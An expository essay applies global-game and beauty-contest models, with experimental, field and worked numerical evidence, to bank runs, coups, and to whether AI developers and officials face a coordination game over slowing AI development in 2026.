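Cornand and Heinemann (2010) measured the effect of publicity directly in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*. Their 288 subjects, mostly students in Strasbourg, played the beauty-contest game in pairs, with a random new partner each round. The computer drew θ between 50 and 450. Each subject saw a private signal of θ and a public signal shared with their partner, and either signal could be off by up to 10 in each direction. After every round, subjects learned the true θ, their partner's choice and their own payoff.

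The two signals were equally accurate, so a person who only wanted to estimate θ should have weighted them equally. Any extra weight on the public signal must come from its being public. Cornand and Heinemann varied r, the weight that the payoffs put on matching the partner. The control sessions in the last column used the same treatments in a different order. The table covers only the second half of any treatment that lasted ten or more rounds.

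| r | Equilibrium weight on the public signal | Observed, main sessions | Observed, control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | not run |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

(When r is exactly 1, any rule that both partners follow is an equilibrium. The 1.00 is the value that the equilibrium weight approaches as r rises to 1.)

Publicity adds weight to a signal, and it adds more when people care more about matching each other, but the effect is much weaker than in equilibrium. At r = 0.5, the publicity multiplier should be 2, but the observed weights imply about 1.3 in the main sessions and 1.2 in the control sessions. At r = 0.25, behaviour was not significantly different from behaviour with no reason to coordinate. Subjects didn't move towards the equilibrium with practice at r = 0.25 or r = 0.5, although those in the main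 sessions played 30 rounds of the same treatment. At r = 1, subjects in the main sessions did move towards it, and their weight on the public signal rose from 0.67 in the first half to 0.77 in the second.

Suppose θ is 200, the public signal is 206 and a subject's private signal is 196. Her best estimate of θ is 201. In equilibrium at r = 0.5 she would choose about 202.7, but a subject using the average weight from the main sessions would choose 201.6.

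One explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. Cornand and Heinemann define a level 1 player as one who ignores what the public signal reveals about her partner, and so gives it a weight of 0.50. A level 2 player chooses the best reply to a level 1 partner, which at r = 0.5 means giving the public signal a weight of 0.625. They conclude that behaviour is closer to level 2 than to equilibrium. The averages in the table for r = 0.5 lie between levels 1 and 2, so the typical subject moved only part of the way from level 1 to level 2.

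Subjects also misjudged what the public signal revealed. When Cornand and Heinemann asked them to estimate θ and guess their partner's estimate, the subjects gave the public signal too little weight in their guesses. This error explains only part of the gap. Many subjects understood the general idea, and 38 per cent wrote unprompted in a questionnaire that the public signal was more informative about the other participant's decision.

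In the pure coordination game, where r is 1, subjects should have ignored their private signals, but they still gave them about a fifth of the weight. In the control sessions, where perfect coordination earned 100 points a round, groups with only private signals averaged 10 points, then 88 once they also had a public signal. Groups that started with only the public signal averaged 92, then 88 once they also had private signals. That drop is not statistically significant, but these groups had more practice by the time they had both signals, which could hide some harm from the private signals. Groups that played the game with both signals early in the main sessions averaged only 77.

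The weaker reaction matters for the dispute over whether publicity does harm. When r = 0.75 and the public signal is one-eighth as precise as the private ones, publishing it raises the loss from 1.00 to 1.33 in equilibrium but lowers it to 0.94 if people reason at level 2. Cornand and Heinemann show that with level-2 reasoning, a more precise public signal always helps in Morris and Shin's game.

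### Misjudging accuracy

This reassurance assumes that people judge the accuracy of the signals correctly. Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014) tested this assumption in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, with 108 participants in groups of six. In each round, participants first estimated θ and then chose an action in the beauty-contest game, using the same two signals for both. The private signal could always be off by up to 10, while the public signal could be off by up to 5, 10 or 20, depending on the stage.

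Comparing each participant's estimate with her action separates the effect of the public signal's accuracy from the effect of its being public. The weight she gives the signal in her estimate shows how accurate she thinks it is, and any extra weight in her action comes from wanting to match the others. The table gives the weights on the public signal for the 72 participants with r at 0.85.

| Largest public error | Estimate: best | Estimate: observed | Action: equilibrium | Action: observed |
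|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

In every row, participants gave a signal more weight when it was public, but the extra weight was less than their own estimates implied it should be. It was smaller still for the other 36 participants, who had r at 0.5.

But the errors in judging accuracy are larger. Participants gave the accurate public signal a weight of 0.86 in their actions, less than the 0.91 its accuracy alone would justify, and gave the inaccurate one a weight of 0.61, more than the 0.39 it would get in equilibrium. Cornand and Baeriswyl conclude that overreaction to publicity matters less than this insensitivity to accuracy. Dale and Morgan (2012) had also found that subjects put too much weight on a poor public signal.

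Part of the gap comes from how errors were distributed in the experiment. All errors up to the limit were equally likely, so the best estimate of θ is the midpoint of the range consistent with both signals. If the public signal is 100 with a maximum error of 5, and the private signal is 103 with a maximum error of 10, θ lies between 95 and 105 and the private signal adds nothing. Participants may not have realized this. But even if the errors had been bell-shaped with the same variances, the best weights in the first and last rows would be 0.80 and 0.20, so the observed weights would still be too close to one half.

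Participants did worst when the public signal was inaccurate, even though misweighting the signals cost them more in that case, so small stakes don't explain the pattern. They seemed to avoid extreme choices when uncertain, and often picked the midpoint between the signals.

These mistakes partly restore the case against publishing inaccurate information. If everyone gives the inaccurate signal a weight of 0.61, the average squared distance between their actions and θ is about 55, compared with about 33 if they all followed their private signals. Cornand and Baeriswyl suggest that it may be better not to publish inaccurate information at all, since people overweight it even when they have no reason to coordinate.

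### Who is paying attention?

Participants in these experiments could hardly miss the public signal on their screens, but people outside the laboratory choose what to read. In *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) gave 144 participants a limited amount of attention to divide between two sources.

The first source contained an error shared by all participants, with a variance of 2. The second had no shared error. Reading either source added a private error, which was smaller the more attention a participant gave that source. Someone who only wanted to estimate θ should have given all her attention to the second source and a weight of 0.25 to the first. With r at 0.85, a participant should have given the first source a weight of 0.87 and all her attention, so that she saw exactly what the others saw.

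Baeriswyl and colleagues call this a double overreaction. If people had kept their attention on the second source, the desire to coordinate would have raised the weight on the first, shared source only from 0.25 to 0.43. The rest of the increase comes from people shifting their attention to the shared source.

| Treatment | Attention to the shared source: best | Attention: observed | Weight on it: best | Weight: observed |
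|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate θ only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Coordinate, choosing attention | 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Coordinate, signals fixed | no choice | no choice | 0.87 | 0.68 |

People paid more attention to the shared source when they wanted to coordinate, but the increase was less than half of what the theory predicts. Only a little over 40 per cent of choices gave it full attention.

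The researchers also asked participants what they expected θ to be and what they expected the others to do, and used the answers to explain why the weight on the shared source fell short. When participants could choose where to direct their attention, giving too little to the shared source lowered its weight by about 10 percentage points, and underestimating how closely others would follow it lowered the weight by about another 14 points. Participants' actions were nearly consistent with their stated beliefs, so most of the shortfall came from misdirected attention and wrong beliefs about others.

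In the treatment with fixed signals, participants put a weight of only 0.69 on the public signal when predicting the average action. Even a participant who thought the others would use the same weights as she did should have put 0.84 on it, because the others' actions partly follow the public signal directly and because it helps her guess their private signals. Participants seem to have overlooked the second reason.

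Szkup and Trevino (2017) let subjects in a regime-change game pay for more precise private signals. According to Baeriswyl and colleagues, this choice changed the usual effects of precision and led to more efficient behaviour.

The attention results may help explain why markets react less than standard models predict when central banks announce their plans for future interest rates. A published statement becomes common knowledge only if people read it and expect others to have read it too. Announcements can also be designed to reduce overreaction. Baeriswyl and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Baeriswyl and Cornand did this either by telling only part of the group or by making the announcement ambiguous. Cornand and Heinemann, and Myatt and Wallace, had derived these two remedies from theory.

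### Signals with no information

An experiment can also use public signals that carry no information about the payoffs. If people still respond, they must be using the signals to coordinate. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2019) did this in *The power of sunspots*, using a coordination game in which the computer drew the signals at random. They varied whether the signals were public, private or both, and how closely the private ones resembled each other.

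When a public signal was salient, groups came to follow it without any prompting, as in the story of the two investors and the televised coin toss. Sunspot equilibria can therefore occur in practice. Adding private signals weakened the effect of the public one, even though neither kind contained any information. Cornand and Heinemann cite a 2009 version of this work as better evidence than their own that irrelevant private signals can impair coordination.

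Subjects also followed private signals when these were highly correlated, although no equilibrium of the game allows it. In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and colleagues reported that more closely correlated signals moved people further from the risk-dominant equilibrium. People in this experiment treated nearly public signals much like public ones, which fits poorly with the theory that almost common knowledge can lead to completely different behaviour from common knowledge.

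The result also qualifies the finding that common information doesn't make behaviour less predictable. Subjects in the currency attack experiment had nothing to coordinate on except θ. If they had also seen a salient but meaningless signal, some groups might have followed it.

### Lenders who learned nothing new

*Public Information and Coordination* (2011), by Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini, is the field study closest to these experiments. It examines an expansion of Argentina's credit registry that forced lenders to share their previously private assessments of borrowers. A bank that had already judged a firm to be weak learned nothing new about the firm when its own assessment became public. But it now had to expect that the firm's other lenders would see the assessment and cut their credit, leaving the firm less able to repay.

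Such banks reduced their lending in anticipation. According to Cornand and Heinemann's summary of a 2009 version, on average, making the information public increased defaults, permanently reduced firms' debt and left firms borrowing from fewer lenders.

For the bank that already held the bad news, this separates the effect of publicity from that of information about as well as field data can, because the bank's view of the firm stayed the same and only its expectations about the other lenders changed. The other lenders did learn something, so the total fall in a firm's credit combines their reaction to the news with all the lenders' reactions to each other.

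The setting also differs slightly from the theoretical example in which someone reads aloud a report everybody has already read. Here, each bank with bad news expected the others to learn it for the first time. The study supports the mechanism behind the multiplier but doesn't provide a number to compare with the 1.2 or 1.3 from the laboratory.

Research on central banks does less to isolate the effect of publicity. Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007) examined how markets responded to statements by members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. They argued, in line with Morris and Shin, that imprecise public information makes the committee's later decisions harder to predict. But a vague or mistaken statement could have this effect even if traders cared only about interest rates and not about what other traders did.

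### Advertising to everyone at once

Advertising offers another way to separate publicity from information, because companies pay for both. A company can reach the same number of people through one very popular programme or through many smaller ones. Viewers learn the same facts about the product either way, but viewers of the popular programme also know that many other people have seen the advertisement.

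This should matter only for goods that people value more if others buy them too. Michael Chwe's example is the Macintosh, which Apple introduced with an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl. It was incompatible with existing machines, so buying one was risky unless many others did too. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), he compares the prices advertisers paid for television time and finds that sellers of such "social" goods tended to choose more popular programmes and to pay more per viewer.

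Chwe's comparison is clever because it keeps the message roughly constant while varying what viewers can infer about each other. But it is less convincing than the Argentine study because companies choose where to advertise. A seller of social goods may also want to reach people who watch little else, or to impress retailers by showing that it can afford the price. The higher price reflects what advertisers expect from a large shared audience. It doesn't measure how much more viewers buy, since an advertiser who believed in the publicity effect would pay extra even if the effect were small.

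### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Many worked in a close community of technology companies and investors who talked to each other constantly, so the run is a natural case for these models.

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues studied Twitter posts about banks. Banks that users had discussed more before the March 2023 bank run lost more of their stock market value during it. The difference was greater for banks with large losses on their assets and many uninsured deposits, so social media appears to have amplified existing weaknesses.

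This evidence doesn't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information. A depositor who reads a post about a bank's losses learns something about the bank, and she can see from the post's popularity that others know it too. If the post is by someone who has just moved his money, she also learns what others are doing, which would matter to her even if she had heard it privately. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare depositors who already knew the same facts but differed in whether they knew that others had seen them.

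Cipriani and colleagues (2024) used high-frequency payment data to identify bank runs and tried to separate the roles of fundamentals and coordination. They found that 22 banks suffered a run in March 2023, many more than failed. Weak banks were more likely to suffer a run, but many banks with similarly bad fundamentals did not. Banks with publicly traded shares were overrepresented among the 22.

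That pattern fits both parts of the theory. Fundamentals mattered, as the theory predicts if there is a threshold, and a falling share price is a public signal that every depositor can see. But listed banks may also have had different depositors, and the share price contains news about the bank. So the study is better evidence that depositors reacted to each other than that they reacted because the signal was public.

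### Coups

Other economists assume that a coordination model is right and use it to interpret data. Schroth and colleagues (2014) did this for runs on short-term corporate debt during the financial crisis. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies the regime-change game to coups in many countries and years.

In their model, each country in each year goes through two stages. People first learn the benefit b of overthrowing the government. If b is zero or less, nothing happens. If it is positive, there is an attempt, and each person decides whether to join after receiving a private signal of the regime's strength. Participants get b if the coup succeeds and lose k if it fails. Dividing both amounts by b + k turns this into the earlier regime-change game, with a cost of attacking of c = k/(b + k). When private signals are very precise, the regime therefore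 falls if its strength is below

θ* = 1 − c = b/(b + k).

The regime falls at any strength below 0.50 if the benefit equals the cost of failure, and at any strength below 0.75 if the benefit is three times that cost.

Baker and colleagues try to separate how much people want a coup from how feasible it is. Over time, coup attempts have become rarer, while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Regimes may have grown stronger, people may have less to gain from overthrowing them, or information may have changed. Ordinary statistical studies of coups do little to distinguish these explanations. Baker and colleagues let a country's characteristics affect the benefit of a coup and the regime's strength separately, so they can ask what would happen if only one of them changed.

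The answer depends heavily on assumptions. The data can distinguish the benefit from the strength only if some characteristics affect just one of them. Another assumption is that an attempt takes place whenever the benefit is positive, so in the model a strong regime makes coups fail but doesn't discourage people from starting them. If plotters hold back when they expect to lose, stronger regimes account for some of the decline in attempts that the model attributes to weaker motives.

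Baker and colleagues also don't test whether a global game describes coups. They use the theory to choose among equilibria and then estimate the payoffs and beliefs that best fit the record, so the model could fit well because it is flexible, not because it is correct. People in the model share a starting belief about how strong the regime is, which works much like a public signal. But the model includes no announcement that tells people only what they already knew, so it can't be used to measure how much an announcement would affect people's behavior just by being public.

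## Is acting on AI risk a coordination game of this kind?

The players and their choices are obvious in a bank run, but with AI risk there are at least two plausible ways to define them. The players could be the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which decide whether to slow down, or governments and their officials, who decide whether to back binding rules. Either situation is a coordination game only if each player gains more from acting when the others act too.

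### Developers deciding whether to slow down

The main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and a few Chinese companies. Each can continue on schedule or slow down by postponing its next training run or release until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. The state, θ, is the harm a developer expects, to itself and to anything else it cares about, if they all continue.

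Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by continuing no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed.

Suppose there are only two developers, and no harm occurs if both slow. If just one slows, a share h of the harm remains. A developer that continues alone also gains 1 in market position at its rival's expense. Slowing then costs 1 whatever the rival does, because it means either losing 1 or giving up the chance to gain 1. The overall gain from slowing is

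(1 − h)θ − 1 if the rival continues, and

hθ − 1 if the rival slows.

If h is above one half, a developer gains more from slowing when its rival slows too, so the game has strategic complementarity. Such a value of h is plausible if one careless developer can cause most of the harm alone. The table uses h = 0.8.

| Expected harm θ | Type of game | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1.25 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both continue |
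| Between 1.25 and 5 | Coordination game | Both continue or both slow |
| Above 5 | Slowing is dominant | Both slow |

The same two companies can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is small and a coordination game when it is larger. If each company observes θ with a small private error, a company at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to slow or continue. Given those odds, it is indifferent between slowing and continuing at θ = 2, and both companies continue when θ is below that.

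Public statements give only part of the information needed to place the real companies in this table. In July 2026, employees of the leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wrote that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing alone. That is true in both the dilemma and the coordination game. The games differ in what a developer would do if all its rivals had already slowed, which the signatories didn't address.

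In a coordination game, a slowdown that everyone expects needs no enforcement. But the developers' requests for legislation suggest that they expect some companies to continue even then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

A law could work without making slowing dominant. Suppose θ is 1, where both developers would continue, and a law penalizes any developer that continues. If the penalty is above 0.2, each will slow if it is sure the other will. Above 0.5, both slow even when small private errors leave them unsure of each other. Above 0.8, each slows whatever the other does.

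### When one developer's restraint tempts another

If a rival's restraint makes continuing more attractive, the developers' actions are strategic substitutes. This could happen if the danger comes mainly from close competitors rushing, since a developer without a rival could take its time. When h = 0.3 and θ = 2, exactly one of the two developers slows down in equilibrium, and each would prefer that the other slow down.

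A developer's position in the race matters too. Suppose θ is 2 and h is 0.5, so that slowing reduces the harm by 1 whatever the other developer does. If the leader slows alone, it loses 1.5 in market position to the laggard. If the laggard slows alone, it loses only 0.5, because it was already behind. The leader then wants to slow only if the laggard does, and the laggard only if the leader doesn't, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium.

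Morris and Shin worked out how substitutes change people's use of signals. Suppose each developer chooses how many weeks to delay, and its best choice is

a = (its estimate of θ) − ρ × (its estimate of the average delay),

where θ is now the delay that would be right if nobody else delayed, and ρ measures how far the others' delays replace its own. In equilibrium, with a public signal y of precision α and private signals x of precision β,

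a = 1/(1 + ρ) × (αy + β(1 + ρ)x) / (α + β(1 + ρ)).

Apart from the factor in front, this is the beauty-contest formula with −ρ in place of r. The publicity multiplier changes from 1/(1 − r) to 1/(1 + ρ), which is below 1. The table shows how much a developer adds to its delay when one of two equally precise signals rises by six weeks.

| How delays are related | Public signal rises | Own private signal rises | Publicity multiplier |
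|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (r = 0.5) | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 |
| Unrelated | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 1 |
| Substitutes (ρ = 1) | 1 week | 2 weeks | 0.5 |

When delays are substitutes, each developer can infer from a public alarm that its rivals will also delay, which reduces its own need to delay. An alarming private test result is weaker evidence that rivals will delay. If everyone could see both signals, each signal would add 1.5 weeks of delay. Compared with that case, developers overreact to private information and underreact to public information. A forecaster who assumed delays were complements would get the direction of the publicity effect wrong.

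### Evidence from their commitments

Some of the developers' behaviour does look like complementarity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

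The replies to Amodei's first essay on the subject, from 12 September, fit the same pattern. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators with employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that AI development needed to be paced and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". But admitting evaluators would put OpenAI at little disadvantage in the race, and agreeing that everyone should go slower would put it at even less. Altman also said OpenAI had been discussing pace for weeks.

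Complementarity may be weaker for slowing down than for adopting safety practices. Amodei concedes that leading the field helps Anthropic draw others towards good practices but also speeds everyone up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy therefore pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If so, racing is also complementary, because one lab's racing gives the others more reason to race.

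Two numbers from November give a rough idea of how much others' behaviour matters to Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose Anthropic would choose 14 days if nobody else waited, and would willingly wait 60 to 90 if everyone did. In the beauty-contest game, that would put r, the weight on matching others, at about 0.8. But Anthropic may want the longer wait only because a law would bind its rivals, and might shorten its own wait if it could. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would behave the same way, so the gap between the two numbers shows that waiting alone puts a developer at a disadvantage, but not whether the game is a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma.

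Conditional promises have the same problem. In June, Anthropic made a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A developer in the coordination range would make such a promise sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it, without expecting to have to keep it, if it was confident that some rival would refuse.

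### Would anyone slow alone?

The global-game argument needs states in which a developer would slow even if it expected every rival to continue. Both Anthropic and OpenAI claim such states exist. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

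Actions are better evidence. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, describes how Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Neither company waited for its rivals to slow down too. But both slowdowns were short, and at the same level of danger a company might accept a six-week delay but refuse a year-long one.

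It is also hard to establish how much the delay harmed Anthropic. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

In the two-developer example, slowing alone becomes worthwhile at θ = 5 when h is 0.8, but only at θ = 20 when h is 0.95. If h is 1, so that a single developer who continues causes all of the harm, slowing alone is never worthwhile. The elimination argument then cannot start from the high-θ end, so "everyone continues" remains an equilibrium however dangerous the situation becomes. Axios reports that some American developers and policymakers fear that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are putting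 advanced capabilities beyond any one company's or government's control. If they are right, h is close to 1 for an American company acting alone.

### What each developer knows

Developers have private signals because they test models internally for months before the public sees them. A company may learn that its own models are harder to control than its rivals'. That would give it a reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals did, and it would also mean that θ differs between companies.

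But these signals share some sources, and will probably share more. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. If the same evaluators work inside several companies, mistakes in their methods will affect all those companies' results. OpenAI has also proposed common benchmarks, including perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

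In the two-developer example, the threshold stays at θ = 2 even with a shared error, because a developer at the cutoff still doesn't know whether its rival's reading is slightly higher or lower than its own. But a shared error can mislead both developers at once. Suppose θ is 2.5, the common error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and personal errors are tiny. There is a 16 per cent chance that the common error pushes both readings below 2, so that both developers continue when both should have slowed.

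Publishing the results of common tests changes the game more, because a precise enough public signal can make "everyone slows" and "everyone continues" both equilibria again.

### A handful of firms

Models of bank runs treat each depositor as too small to affect the outcome, but there are only a few leading AI developers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Each can change the danger by itself, and a large player can shift the threshold for everyone else.

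Coordination should be easier with fewer developers. Suppose again that slowing lowers each developer's payoff by 1 and that the harm θ disappears only if all n developers slow. With small private errors, a developer at the cutoff thinks every number of others slowing is equally likely. Its decision to slow then reduces the harm by θ/n on average, so it breaks even at θ = n. The cutoff is the same however unevenly the harm falls as developers slow one by one, as long as each reduces it by at least as much as the one before. Going from two developers to five therefore raises the level θ must exceed for them to slow from 2 to 5.

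A large firm can also lead by example if others can see what it does. With two developers, h = 0.8 and θ = 1.6, both continue if they decide at the same time. If one visibly slows first, the other gains 0.28 by following, so the leader can expect it to follow. But at θ = 1, the other would lose 0.2 by following. A visible pause would therefore help to show whether the developers face a coordination game or a dilemma.

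The pauses of 2026 were not visible enough for that. According to Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its training run, and nobody outside will see the new one. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. Tools that let developers verify each other's slowdowns might be enough in a coordination game, but a dilemma would also require penalties.

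Competition law limits what the companies can promise each other in the meantime. The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) describes a lawsuit that four users brought against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. The users argue that Amodei's essay was an offer to restrict output and that his rivals' posts accepted it. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and sharing information about threats lawful, but thinks an agreement to slow innovation comes close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. So the companies can safely pool what they know about θ, but doing so may create several equilibria, and an agreement to select one of them would be legally risky.

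The employees who signed the July letter fit the crowd model better than their employers do. Signing alone would presumably be riskier than signing with a thousand others, including, for Anthropic's staff, their own chief executive. The version that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* had 1,224 employee signatures. The signatories included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

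Signing was also easy because signers were calling only for preparations, not for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down the danger. Thezvi defended the compromise as about the strongest wording that could still attract so many prominent signatories. Because of this compromise, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

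### Other models of the race

No established global-game model of AI risk seems to exist, and formal work on AI races mostly uses other games. The thresholds above come from worked examples with numbers chosen for convenience.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence. It identifies a "suicide region", where each country races even though it expects a net loss from racing, because being beaten would be worse. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

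That conclusion depends on what would happen if both waited. Suppose arriving first is worth −1 and arriving second is worth −4. If both countries race, each is equally likely to arrive first or second, so racing is worth −2.5 on average. If waiting together is worth 0, a country that trusts its rival to wait also prefers to wait. But waiting makes sense only for a country at least 60 per cent sure that its rival will wait, so racing is the risk-dominant choice. A voluntary pause could still hold, with the payoffs unchanged, if it made each country confident enough that the other would wait. This one-shot version leaves out timing, which is central to the paper's game, and a country that can break a pause at any moment may be harder to trust.

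*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the two-developer game, self-interest does this once θ is high enough. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that cooperation was a major challenge in role-playing exercises, where powerful actors were tempted to see AI as a race and neglect the threats they shared. This supports the pessimists about behaviour, but it doesn't show which kind of game the actors are in, because people fail to cooperate in both dilemmas and coordination games.

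### Governments and officials

Countries deciding whether to accept binding limits on AI development face payoffs similar to the developers'. A country that restrains its own companies may fall behind one that doesn't. There may be even fewer important players than there are among developers. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

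Amodei wants the United States to seek such coordination while keeping its export controls. The two-player game suggests how the two could fit together. Suppose the controls halve the ground China could gain if the United States slowed alone, from 1 to 0.5. With h at 0.8, the United States would then slow alone at θ = 2.5 instead of 5, and China would be willing to match an American slowdown at about θ = 0.63 instead of 1.25. The example leaves out any effect of the controls on China's trust in the United States.

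Within one country, the players are legislators and other officials, who choose whether to back a bill publicly. Suppose an official gains g by backing a bill that passes, loses 1 by backing one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. The gain g rises with the danger, and each official has a slightly noisy private estimate of g. If the bill needs half of the officials, an official at the cutoff between backing it and staying out sees an even chance of success, so officials back it when they estimate that g is above 1. If it needs 60 per cent, an official at the cutoff sees a 40 per cent chance, and the required g rises to 1.5.

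This assumes that officials gain from being among the bill's supporters. An official who cares only about whether the bill passes has no reason to hurt herself politically by supporting it once it has enough votes without her. Her support and that of others are complements until the bill is close to passing, and substitutes after that.

Some officials seem willing to move early. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, though that is a smaller step than binding his own country's companies. Others oppose the proposed rules whatever their colleagues do. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the many firms that build small custom models cannot. Learning that most other officials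 favoured the plan would not resolve that objection.

At the beginning of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new US laws on AI. The delay could mean that many officials would back rules but are waiting for each other, or that many share Sacks's view. Only officials who are waiting for each other are playing a coordination game. They probably have little private information about AI, since most learn about it from the same company disclosures and news reports. When public information dominates this much, a global game may no longer select a single outcome.

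## What do the models predict about official statements on AI risk?

An official statement about the risks of AI works much like the public signal y for legislators and other officials. Suppose some of them would back stricter rules if enough others did. They are then playing the investment game, with backing the rules in place of investing. Here θ is the strength of the case for acting, and a warning is a high y.

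The predictions below are inferences from this game and the beauty-contest game, with illustrative numbers. The statements and the events that followed are documented, but it is much harder to show that the statements caused those events.

### Four kinds of statement

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces its origins to a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The summit's Bletchley Declaration emphasised that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI, and the leaders there asked for a shared base of evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report's second edition, published in February 2026. The countries that nominated members of its advisory panel include China but not the United States. The writers had full control of the text, although the UK AI Security Institute supplied part of the secretariat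 and several leading AI developers reviewed drafts.

That institute, a government body, also publishes results from its own tests of advanced models. Developers make formal declarations too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached a danger threshold. That month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the United States and China announced a dialogue on the subject.

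The table gives a rough judgement of how each kind of statement fits the models.

| Statement | Who can tell that others heard it | Precision about the danger | Interests of its author |
|---|---|---|---|
| International scientific report | Officials who attend the summits | Fairly high for current systems, low for 2030 | Independent writers, with a partly British secretariat |
| State institute's test results | Mostly specialists | High, but only for the models and tasks tested | Needs developers' cooperation |
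| Developer's declaration | Rivals, customers and regulators | Shows only whether a model passed a line | Faces pressure to restrict the model, but may gain prestige |
| Statements by heads of government | Almost everyone | Low | Votes, industry and national rivalry |

A developer's interests are the hardest to interpret. It has little reason to make a false declaration if declaring forces it to restrict a profitable model. But a dangerous model is also a powerful one, so a declaration may impress customers. Suppose officials start out thinking there is an even chance that a model has crossed the line, and that the developer would declare 90 per cent of real crossings. If it would also declare a crossing in 10 per cent of cases where there was none, a declaration raises the officials' estimate to 90 per cent. If it would do so in 40 per cent of those cases for the sake of prestige, the estimate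 rises only to 69 per cent.

### Broadcasts and briefings

The models predict that a broadcast influences people more than private briefings with the same content. With θ at 0.5, half the officials back the rules without a warning. A warning of y = 1, as precise as their own information, raises the share to 69 per cent if each official thinks she alone was briefed, and to 83 per cent if they all hear it in a broadcast.

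The American system for reviewing new AI models relies on confidential information. In June 2026, the president ordered a voluntary process that lets the government examine frontier AI models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the framework for these reviews is itself secret. In global games models, a confidential finding can change what the government does, but legislators can't learn from it what other legislators know.

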